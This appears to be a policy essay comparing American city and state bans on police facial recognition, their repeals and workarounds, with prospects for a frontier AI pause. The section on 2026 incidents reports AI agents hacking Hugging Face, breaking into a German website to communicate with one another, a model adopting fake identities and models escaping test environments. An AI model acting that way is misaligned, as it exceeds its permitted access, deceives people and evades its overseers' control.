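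*Gender Shades* tested how accurately software guessed people's gender. Identifying a person is a different task, so the study did not measure how often a police search would pick the wrong person. Amazon raised this objection in 2019, after Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that its software had a 31 per cent error rate for darker-skinned women.

In December 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of face matching. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of 8 million people. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, many of them falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In database searches like those police run, false matches were most common for Black women. But some of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable gap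 in these searches, so the problem was not inherent in the technology.

The first known wrongful arrests came to light later still. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches. A facial recognition search using a blurred still from a shop camera had returned his old driving licence photo. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him out of a set of pictures. The New York Times reported the case on June 24, 2020, the day Boston's council voted for its ban. Later that year, reporters uncovered the 2019 arrests of Michael Oliver in Detroit and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. Parks had spent ten days in jail. All three men are Black.

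San Francisco's supervisors voted for a ban in May 2019 without the NIST results or a publicly known victim of a false match. Detroit had two of the first three known victims and never passed a ban. Its council renewed the software contract in 2020, and the city agreed to tighter rules on how police use matches when it settled with Williams in 2024. An identifiable victim was neither necessary for a ban nor enough to produce one. San Francisco did have a forecast of mass surveillance, which residents found easy to believe because many of them already distrusted the police.

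### The campaign, the protests and the councils

In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began promoting a model law requiring police to get a council's approval before acquiring surveillance technology. San Francisco's ordinance follows that model and adds the ban on facial recognition. In 2018 the ACLU's Northern California branch published records showing that Amazon had supplied its software, Rekognition, to police in Florida and Oregon.

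That July the ACLU used Rekognition to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. People of colour made up about 20 per cent of Congress but nearly 40 per cent of the false matches. Amazon objected, with some justification, that the ACLU had left the software at its default setting and that police should require a much higher confidence score. The test was far weaker scientifically than NIST's, but it cost the ACLU $12.33 and made the problem hard for legislators to ignore.

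Groups with different concerns backed the San Francisco ordinance, including the ACLU, the EFF, and Muslim and Asian American civil rights organisations. In June 2019 the ACLU of Massachusetts started its own campaign, and Somerville banned the technology that month. By the time Boston's councillors considered a ban, they had several nearby laws to copy.

On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. In June, several large technology companies suspended sales of facial recognition to the police. Boston's council voted for a ban a month after the murder, and Portland, New Orleans and Minneapolis passed bans within nine months. But the protests were about police violence rather than facial recognition, and San Francisco and several other cities had passed bans before they began. The protests seem to have sped up a campaign that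 already had evidence, sponsors and a draft law. Without that preparation, public anger might well have led to other police reforms instead.

Police unions and conservative advocacy groups lobbied against the bans, but their members' livelihoods did not depend on facial recognition. Boston's police commissioner, William Gross, told councillors that he was not interested in the technology while it misidentified people.

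Campaigners also benefited from working through city councils. A council governs its own police, so a majority of its dozen or so members can ban police use of facial recognition within weeks. Campaigners who lost in one city could try another, while the technology's defenders had to win everywhere to prevent a first ban. Advocates of a frontier AI pause are in the opposite position, because the pause may fail if most developers stop but one large developer carries on.

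### Forty campaigns against algorithms

The city bans belong to a larger group of cases in which organisations stopped developing or using an algorithm because of the harm it did or might do. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines how this happens. The researchers drew cases from earlier research, three databases of AI incidents and conversations with experts, and chose 40 for close study, 16 of them from outside the United States. They built a timeline for each from news reports, court documents and other public material, then looked for recurring events. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time of writing.

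That 60 per cent is not the success rate of such campaigns. The researchers chose cases partly for variety and good documentation, so obscure failures are probably missing. They also counted a system as abandoned if at least one user dropped it. PredPol, a program for predicting where crime will happen, counts as abandoned although only some of the dozens of American police departments that bought it gave it up.

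Johnson and colleagues describe six phases, which can repeat or overlap. First, someone discovers that an algorithm exists or does harm. Critics then investigate it and publicise their findings, and the organisation responsible responds, sometimes only after months or years. A decision is then made to repair, keep or drop the algorithm. In the last phase, which the researchers call "death", the organisation stops using the algorithm and people seek redress for past decisions.

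Independent audits were among the critics' most effective tools, and many organisations cited one of them, *Gender Shades*, when they adopted moratoriums on facial recognition. Press coverage could bring quick results. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting software for assessing the risk of child mistreatment when the Associated Press ran a story about it, and the department decided to stop two weeks later. Court cases were much slower. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care had been cut by an algorithm spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they won a settlement. Laws that plainly forbid a type of algorithm took far less time than litigation. Johnson and colleagues cite Somerville, which legislated before city employees had begun using facial recognition.

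In most of the successful cases, though, the organisation that built or used the algorithm chose to drop it without a law forcing it to. That looks harder for frontier AI. When a Korean start-up withdrew its chatbot, or Twitter stopped using a program to crop photographs, the company gave up one product or feature. A frontier developer that stops training new models while its rivals continue may lose its whole position in the market.

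Other findings are more encouraging for a pause. Algorithms in consumer products were abandoned faster than those that governments used on people who often didn't know about them, and many people use frontier models directly. Stand-alone systems were also easier to abandon than those that other work depended on. When courts struck down algorithms that allocated home care, for example, officials had to find a replacement quickly. A frontier pause would mostly avoid this problem, because existing models could stay in service and nobody depends on a model that hasn't been trained. Investors and developers counting on the next model would lose the most.

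Public knowledge is a weaker point. Many of the 40 algorithms ran for months or years before outsiders learned of them, and a company can train a frontier model and use it internally before outsiders can examine it. Johnson and colleagues also warn that their phases may not fit recent general-purpose AI. Every relevant law they found restricted the use of an algorithm, not its development.

### Forecast harms and the incidents of 2026

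Existing AI models have victims, such as people whose work companies used for training without permission. But a halt to more capable models would leave those companies' current products running. Pause campaigners worry most that people will lose control of a much more powerful system. For years, the case for expecting this rested on theoretical arguments and laboratory tests.

During 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, began to cause trouble outside the laboratory. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, in May, OpenAI models broke into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. The public learned of that break-in only in September, weeks after OpenAI officials did. Irwin also cites Britain's AI Security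 Institute, which found that an Anthropic model had taken on several fake identities.

Legislators responded to such events. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported that the bill would also let the government order a shutdown or restrict a risky model. According to its official summary, another July bill covers critical safety incidents that include "loss of control" and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

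These incidents are small examples of what campaigners have predicted, so the comparison with facial recognition is closer than it was in 2023. They already provide evidence of the danger, just as a false match provides evidence of a flaw in a police system. But the known targets were a company and a website, and no victim has become as well known as Robert Williams. San Francisco's vote suggests that campaigners don't need a well-known victim if the public already finds their predictions believable.

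The conclusion people draw from an incident may matter more than how shocking it is. Williams's arrest persuaded many people to support a ban on police use of facial recognition, but Detroit concluded that police should use it more carefully. Someone who reads about escaped agents can likewise ask for stronger containment or a working off switch instead of a halt to training. The kill switch bill takes that approach. To use the incidents as support for a pause, campaigners would have to show that developers can't fix the problem while continuing to build more capable models.

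### Who could stop a frontier model

The American executive branch has already restricted frontier models on its own. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a presidential order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models only ten days earlier. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release in early July.

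This is good evidence that a government can quickly hold back a finished model, even when its developer is large and valuable. It is much weaker evidence about a pause, because the controls restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training others. The arrangement also lacks a public text that binds officials until it is repealed, which is what made the city bans durable enough to study. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration describes its framework for new models as voluntary and had still not published it in October. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

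Three proposals in Congress would put powers of this kind into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. As of December 4, 2026, none was law.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
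|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would test models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the government could block | Models it judges dangerous, though without binding federal safety standards | The release of any advanced model it has not approved | The release of models it judges unacceptably dangerous, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |
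| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists three Republicans among the bill's six sponsors, including Jay Obernolte, who led it with Trahan. That version would have let the Commerce Department suspend both the development and the deployment of a model, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

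Targeted News Service reported that Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company denied approval might still be free to use the model in its own research, as it might under any halt on release.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes further because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think that this power and another to require human oversight would in effect let the regulator forbid fully automated AI research. The bill would limit the pace of AI development rather than pause it, though a regulator might try to set the permitted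 growth close to zero. Companies would probably challenge that in court.

The bill's sponsors tie it to the year's incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models escape from test environments and hack other firms. The draft's emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. By then, the models that prompted the bill could be several generations old.

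Getting any of these bills through Congress is also much harder than passing a city ordinance. San Francisco's supervisors needed only a week between their first vote and final passage, whereas a federal bill must pass both chambers and can be vetoed by the president. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. That week, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The proposals have become more ambitious since then.

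### Whether there is a coalition

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had also signed, launched his own AI company that year.

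The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four published a critical reply within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling AI-generated material, but accused it of spreading fear and hype about imaginary digital minds. In their view, the harm came from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems and holding them accountable for the results.

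Gebru had also co-written *Gender Shades*, so one of the people whose research helped to win the facial recognition bans declined to support the best-known call for a pause. The four authors did not think that AI development was unstoppable. They described the race to build larger models as a series of choices made for profit. Groups that opposed police facial recognition could disagree about the main danger and still want the same ordinance, but a six-month halt to larger models would not have given the four authors the disclosure rules they wanted.

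By 2026 some critics of the industry were objecting on different grounds. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to the plan for slower development from Anthropic's Dario Amodei because it would let the industry design its own limits, which companies could revise whenever the limits got in their way. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that nothing about its future is inevitable. Karpf also thinks Amodei is sincere, though not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

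Karpf focuses on Amodei's offer to give outside evaluators desks at Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argues that evaluators are hardly independent if a company's funders pay them as much as its engineers earn, and that evaluators who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its client's fraud.

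A statute could meet much of this objection. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators inside the companies would answer to the government, so a developer could not dismiss them over inconvenient findings. Pay would remain a problem, because government salaries are far below those at frontier laboratories. Karpf's argument is therefore compatible with a legally enforced slowdown, unlike the 2023 reply, which expressed doubts about the danger itself. This doesn't show that the earlier critics have changed their minds.

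There are signs of a wider alliance in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, have announced a bill to ban superintelligence, while Moran and Maloy, both Republicans, have backed narrower measures. Unlike the supporters of the city ordinances, these politicians do not share a single demand. A poll published by Transformer, the newsletter Hashim and colleagues write for, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Transformer also expects AI political groups to spend far more in 2028 than they did on the 2026 midterms. Some of that money will come from opponents much richer than the police unions that fought the city bans.

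## Did the bans last? Repeals, exceptions and workarounds

The argument from precedent also depends on the bans having held. A ban can fail because legislators repeal or weaken it, or because police keep using the technology despite the law. Both happened in New Orleans, and the city's history shows how pressure on a ban builds.

### New Orleans repeals its ban

The New Orleans City Council voted 6 to 1 in December 2020 to ban facial recognition. A month earlier, after years of official denials, local reporters had revealed that detectives were sending photographs to the state police and the FBI for matching. The police department had no policy on using the technology. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, police superintendent Shaun Ferguson told the council he'd had "no idea" that his department had access to it.

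The ordinance resembled Boston's, including the exemption for evidence that the city had neither produced nor requested. Councilman Jason Williams and a campaign group, Eye on Surveillance, had drafted a much broader law with oversight of the city's whole surveillance system. Most of those provisions were cut before the vote.

New Orleans adopted its ban when crime was a minor worry. According to Myers's *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*, murders had recently fallen to their lowest level in decades. Homicide reports then rose 67 per cent over two years, compared with the two years before, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). In the first half of 2022 the city had 145 murders, far more per head than any other in the country. The mayor, the police and several business and civic groups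 pressed the council to lift the ban.

Council member Eugene Green introduced a bill to lift the ban in February 2022, withdrew it, and returned with a narrower version that kept predictive policing illegal. The council passed it 4 to 2 on July 21. During the debate, council member Lesli Harris asked how often the police had used facial recognition before the ban and what had come of it. The sergeant representing the department had no figures, so the council voted without evidence that the ban had hampered any investigation.

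The police still could not run searches themselves, but they could now ask state analysts to run them. Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* reported that the ordinance covered 39 violent crimes. A police supervisor approves each search, although the article said a judge had to. An amendment requiring judicial review failed in July because a council member whose vote might have carried it was ill. Its supporters tried again two weeks later, but The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) explains that they removed the requirement after criminal court judges objected that nobody had shown them how the technology worked.

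The August ordinance added quarterly reports to the council and barred searches in investigations of abortion or of consensual sex between adults. Detectives must first exhaust other ways of identifying a suspect, and at least two state examiners must agree before they return a match. The ban had lasted about 19 months. On paper, the rules that replaced it left the police much more restricted than in 2020, when they had been searching without any policy.

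### The live network nobody voted for

The new rules governed little of the facial recognition that followed. Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. Businesses and residents host its roughly 5,000 cameras, about 200 of which can recognise faces. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that since early 2023 these cameras had been comparing passers-by with a watchlist that Lagarde compiled. When the software found a match, an app gave officers the person's name and location.

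This was live use, which the 2022 ordinance did not allow. The council had permitted searches for specific suspects in violent crimes and had ruled out facial recognition as a general "surveillance tool". Most of the arrest reports the Post obtained did not disclose the use of the technology, and the police included none of these cases in their mandatory reports to the council. At least four of the people arrested were charged only with nonviolent crimes.

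Detectives found the official route slow, which gave them a reason to prefer the private network. According to police records, the official route had helped produce one arrest since October 2022. Project NOLA claims that its cameras played a role in at least 34 arrests, but nobody can verify the number because neither the city nor the nonprofit publishes a full list of cases.

Anne Kirkpatrick, by then the police superintendent, paused the alerts in April 2025, two months after the Post began asking for records. Jason Williams, who had sponsored the 2020 ban and was now the district attorney, defended the arrangement, arguing that a call from Lagarde was no different from a call from a neighbour who had seen a crime through the window. But the police often approached Lagarde first. In one case a detective gave Lagarde stills of a man who had snatched a phone, and Lagarde used facial recognition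 to suggest a name. After police got a warrant, Lagarde put the man on the watchlist, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter.

Green and another council member, Oliver Thomas, proposed to make the practice legal. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) describes an ordinance that would have allowed live facial recognition for finding missing people and investigating 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The city could have hired Project NOLA or, as Kirkpatrick preferred, built its own system. In *Project Dystopia*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Agaro (2025) replied that police who had ignored modest limits should not get wider powers, and urged the council to restore the 2020 ban.

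Immigration enforcement gave opponents a new argument. The ordinance would have forbidden the use of its data for immigration enforcement, but a Louisiana law that took effect in August 2025 makes it a crime for local officials to refuse requests for help from federal immigration agents. Council member JP Morrell concluded that the city could not keep its promise. After several postponements, Thomas withdrew the ordinance that month, and his mayoral campaign said it needed "further study", according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The council had yielded to concerns about crime in 2022 but did not do so again in 2025, partly because people had a more concrete reason to fear surveillance.

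The cameras kept running after the proposal failed. In Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), Lagarde says that his staff still send the city's police "unsolicited" tips when the cameras detect someone the police want. Project NOLA restored officers' remote access to its ordinary video in November, after a separate dispute, but Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that the automatic face alerts stayed off.

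Emails obtained by a privacy researcher suggest that the pause was narrower than it sounded. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), written for the ACLU, reports that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects to locate in November 2025, seven months after the pause began. When the researcher complained, the department replied that these requests did not count as "use" of facial recognition. The records end that month, so they do not show whether the practice continued into 2026. A draft revision of the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* would let officers use the technology to locate people as well as identify them, with a lieutenant's approval.

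Developments in 2026 point in both directions. Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* reported in August that Project NOLA's cameras were still multiplying. A month later the city refused to join a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing, according to Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”*

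### Virginia, California and Vermont

Virginia's ban took effect in July 2021 and lasted exactly a year. It barred local police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a state statute expressly authorised it, and in 2022 the legislature passed such a statute. The new law lists permitted uses, such as identifying a suspect, a victim or a body. The software must have scored at least 98 per cent for correct matches in federal tests, with little variation between demographic groups. An operator who searches for an unauthorised purpose commits a misdemeanour.

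Like the New Orleans ordinance, the Virginia law forbids live tracking and does not treat a match as sufficient grounds for an arrest. Security Sales & Integration's *New Orleans Reverses Facial Recognition Ban Amid Rising Murder Rate* notes that both also require supervisors to review searches in advance. Virginia had no facial recognition statute before 2021, so its police now face more rules than they did before the ban. The ban failed within a year if its aim was to keep facial recognition out of policing, but it succeeded if the aim was to stop police from using the technology until legislators had written rules.

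California's measure was narrower from the start. It stopped police from using facial recognition with body cameras for three years from January 2020, after legislators had cut down an earlier proposal for a permanent ban. A 2022 bill to make the rule permanent did not pass, and the moratorium expired at the end of that year. Because the rule had an expiry date, its opponents didn't need to win a vote to repeal it, while its supporters had to assemble a new majority during a crime wave to keep it.

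Vermont has kept its restriction. In 2020 it prohibited police from using facial recognition until the legislature approved a use, with a small exception for drones. The following year legislators added an exception for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children. An officer who already has a picture of a victim or suspect may use the software to search for that face in devices and files lawfully seized in the case. Police still can't search a driving licence database for a burglar. The 2021 exception is much narrower than the long list of ordinary police work that Virginia authorised, and few people would oppose it.

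### San Francisco's police ask their neighbours

San Francisco's ban is still in the city's code, but the rules around it have loosened further since the 2019 amendment on devices with built-in face recognition. In March 2024, voters approved Proposition E, which made it easier for police to use drones and public cameras and let them try new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the Board of Supervisors. SFist's *SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban* (2024) reports that the measure also lets police fly drones equipped with facial recognition. If so, voters created an exception for live facial recognition, the use that most worried the ban's supporters.

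The police had already found another way round the rule. MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run photographs of suspects through their facial recognition software. San Francisco's police had made five such requests since 2019, none of which produced a match, and Austin's had made at least 13 since 2020, according to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*. Some of the Austin searches appear to have produced matches.

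San Francisco's ban already covered this workaround because it applied to information from facial recognition, so the problem was weak enforcement rather than a gap in the text. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, described the result in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*: "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

Judging by the known requests, San Francisco's ban greatly reduced police searches, though SFist wondered whether it was a "sham ban". New York's police, who serve a city about ten times as large, reported 9,850 facial recognition requests in 2019 alone. At that rate, San Francisco's police would have made nearly a thousand a year. If the five known requests in five years were the only ones, the ban prevented almost all the searches that police might otherwise have made. The true number may be higher,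 since officers who break a rule have little reason to record it, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher for the ban to have made no difference.

The violations in New Orleans, San Francisco and Austin came to light mainly through journalists, an activist and public records requests. The New Orleans council had a reporting system to show how police used facial recognition, but the police left out the live alerts. A frontier pause that relied on developers to report their own training runs would have the same weakness, and private companies do not have to answer public records requests. This is a strong reason for the chip monitoring and inspections in the more detailed pause proposals.

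### How many bans still stand

There is no official register of what has happened to the American bans, so any count has to rely on ordinances and press reports. The table covers 15 places that had adopted a ban or moratorium by the end of 2021, including the best-known cities and all three states discussed above. It leaves out Springfield, Massachusetts, and smaller places such as Jackson, Mississippi, where a later change could easily go unnoticed.

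| Position in December 2026 | Places | Number |
|---|---|---|
| In force, with no reported repeal or major change | Austin, Berkeley, Boston, Brookline, Cambridge, Minneapolis, Northampton, Portland (Oregon), Somerville | 9 |
| In force, but amended | San Francisco and Vermont (loosened), Oakland (widened in 2021) | 3 |
| Repealed and replaced with rules on use | New Orleans, Virginia | 2 |
| Expired | California | 1 |

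On this count, 12 of the 15 measures (80 per cent) survive, including 11 of the 12 in cities and towns. These totals are provisional, because the absence of a reported repeal is weaker evidence than a check of each city's current code. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation listed at least 17 municipalities with bans, and even if the five not counted here had all dropped theirs, roughly two thirds of the 17 would remain.

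Weighting places by population makes the record much less favourable. Virginia has about 8.6 million people, while the 12 places where a ban survives have about 5 million combined. Local bans lasted much better than state bans, although three states are too few to establish a pattern. State legislators answer to suburbs and rural areas as well as to the liberal cities where most bans passed, and their decisions affect many more police forces. A national frontier pause would need support from an even more varied electorate, so the state measures may be a better guide to its prospects than Somerville's ban.

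The Post cited a 2025 tally by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, which found that four states and at least 19 other cities explicitly barred police from using facial recognition live. Places on the list may still allow retrospective searches, as Virginia does, so the tally is not a count of surviving bans. But two of the four states, Maryland and Montana, passed their laws after the reversals of 2022, so opposition to live use was spreading while the movement for complete bans was losing ground.

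A more recent refusal came in February 2026, when Milwaukee's police stopped using facial recognition after residents had opposed it at public meetings. *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present* (Blake, 2026) reports that prosecutors were still pursuing cases in which investigators had used it before the halt. The police department, not the city council, announced the halt, so it may be easier to reverse than an ordinance.

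### Whether fear of crime undoes restraint

Sceptics can read this history as evidence that restraint lasts only until it becomes inconvenient. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) presented New Orleans as part of a wider retreat from bans. The association represents companies that sell the technology, so it had an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits events in New Orleans well, since the council banned facial recognition when murders were low and brought it back when they were high.

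Rising crime can't have been enough on its own to cause the repeals. Austin and Portland, Oregon, both had more homicides in 2021 than in any previous year, and both kept their bans. Reuters also mentioned increased lobbying by developers, and New Orleans's mayor and police chief campaigned openly for repeal. By the time of the 2025 proposal, violent crime in New Orleans was at a historic low. Supporters relied instead on shocking events, including a New Year's Day attack that killed 14 people on Bourbon Street and the escape of ten prisoners in May.

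A recession, a war or a disease that a more capable model might help to cure could put the same pressure on a frontier pause that a crime wave puts on a facial recognition ban. Opponents could point to a specific benefit of ending the pause, while nobody would see the disaster that the pause had prevented. Facial recognition bans were easier to defend in this respect because wrongful arrests continued in places without them, which reminded people what the bans were for. A pause that stopped dangerous models from being built anywhere would also stop the incidents that had persuaded people to support it. Existing models would still cause some trouble, but opponents could say that this was a reason to manage those models better rather than to keep the pause.

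Defenders of the precedent can reasonably point out that most of the city bans survived and that both repeals left stricter laws than had existed before the bans. In New Orleans, however, police use of the technology became far more intrusive despite the stricter law. Before 2020, the city's police sent individual photographs to outside agencies. After the ban's repeal, they received live alerts from about 200 cameras. The repeal did not authorise these alerts, and the technology had also become cheaper in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much the repeal contributed.

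Virginia's replacement law resembles what Carlsmith calls green-lighting, since it lets police use a system that has passed specified tests. If a similar licensing law replaced a frontier AI pause, many of the pause's supporters would regard that as a success, provided the tests measured the danger that worried them. Writing such a law was easier for Virginia because a federal laboratory already had a way to measure how accurately software matches faces. Developers and governments have no comparable test to show that a much more capable AI model is safe, and a licensing law passed under pressure might require whatever tests were available.

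### How long a pause would need and what a lapse would do

Virginia's ban lasted 12 months, New Orleans' about 19 and California's moratorium 36. All three lasted longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed waiting and the six-month halt the 2023 open letter called for. If a pause needs to last only a few months, even the failed bans are encouraging precedents.

Some pause proposals would need to last many years, and the surviving bans matter more for judging those. San Francisco's is seven and a half years old, and all 12 survivors in the table have passed five years. The three bans that ended did so within three years of taking effect. One explanation is that a ban becomes easier to keep once police have adjusted to it. Another is that the crime wave of 2020 to 2022 happened to fall in the bans' early years, and a later one might have ended more of them. The bans have faced only one national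 wave of pressure, so we can't tell the two explanations apart.

A frontier pause might become harder to maintain over time. As chips and training methods improve, many more companies might be able to afford a training run several years later that only a few could afford at the start. Facial recognition also became cheaper, and Project NOLA's founder was able to begin adding live recognition with an $87,000 bequest. But that gave one city's police access to a private camera network and did not defeat the ban in Boston.

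City bans and a pause differ even more in the consequences of a lapse than in its likelihood. When San Francisco's police sent out five photographs, the ban still protected everyone whose photograph they did not send. The damage from breaches of a city ban grows roughly in proportion to their number, whereas a single breach might be enough to make a pause fail. If, for illustration, ten organisations could carry out a forbidden training run and each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, the chance of at least one run in five years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Compliance of 99 per cent might therefore not be enough for a pause, although it would be a great success for a city council.

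That calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes every breach is equally serious. A run slightly above the ceiling might produce a model only a little more capable than existing ones, and inspectors who caught it could stop the next. A large training run is also harder to hide than an emailed photograph. These differences make a pause easier to enforce than a facial recognition ban, even though the pause has to meet a much higher standard.

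Only part of the harm from a lapse in a city ban can be undone. Randal Reid, a Black man from Georgia, spent nearly a week in jail after police in Louisiana relied on a false match, although, as Agaro recounts, he had never been to the state. A court can compensate someone like Reid but cannot undo his time in jail. The Milwaukee prosecutions show that old searches can affect people even after police stop making new ones. But a city can still refuse the technology after a lapse, because its council can restore the ban and Project NOLA's hosts can unplug their cameras.

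Whether a society could resume a broken AI pause would depend on what developers had built in the meantime. If a new model remained on its developer's servers and under control, a government could order the company to stop using it, as the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models suggest. If someone had copied the model's files, or if the model could resist being shut down, returning to the earlier position might be impossible. An announced end to a pause would at least give governments time to prepare, as Virginia's police had time to write policies before their new law took effect. They would not have that time if the breach were secret, like New Orleans' live alerts, which ran for about two years before the public learned of them.

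## What the bans cost

A city can keep a ban for years because nobody much misses what it forbids. If the facial recognition bans lasted for that reason, they are weak evidence that a frontier AI pause is feasible, because a pause would take something valuable from powerful companies and possibly from sick people. The strength of this argument depends on what police were doing with the technology when the bans passed and what it could have done for them later.

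### What San Francisco and Boston police were using

San Francisco's police said in early 2019 that they had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017. That December, Wired reported that the department also had a contract with DataWorks Plus, running to the summer of 2020, for a database of arrest photographs and software to search it by face. The department dismantled the search software after the ban. It had paid for the software, but if its own account is right, detectives were not using it regularly.

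Boston's police used video-analysis software that offered face recognition only in a newer version, which the department had not installed. But detectives did use face searches before the ban, although the city had said that its police never did. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, cites records of this obtained by the ACLU of Massachusetts. The state's transportation department ran such searches on its driving licence photographs for any police force that asked. The records also list requests from Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville, so some police use in Somerville came before its ban, although the study of 40 abandoned algorithms suggests otherwise. They list none from Northampton, Springfield, Easthampton or Worcester, which all passed bans.

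New York's police reported 2,510 possible matches from their 9,850 facial recognition requests in 2019, so a ban would have deprived them of about seven leads a day. Neither New York nor Detroit, another heavy user, banned the technology. The early bans came mostly from places with little to lose, as one would expect if the decision depends on how much a place would lose.

### What the searches produce

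Few police forces publish what happens after a search. After New Orleans repealed its ban, its police had to report to the city council, and Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* gives the figures for October 2022 to July 2023. Officers made 15 requests. They cancelled one after identifying the suspect by other means, and the department refused another because the crime did not qualify. The other 13 searches led to no arrests and produced five possible identities, two of which reviewers judged to be bad matches.

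Detroit's police used facial recognition less after a legal settlement tightened the rules, from about 100 times in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit. The department has no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody knows what it lost by cutting back. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2025) cites a former Detroit police chief's estimate that the system would misidentify suspects in 96 per cent of cases if officers relied on the software alone, without an investigator checking the results.

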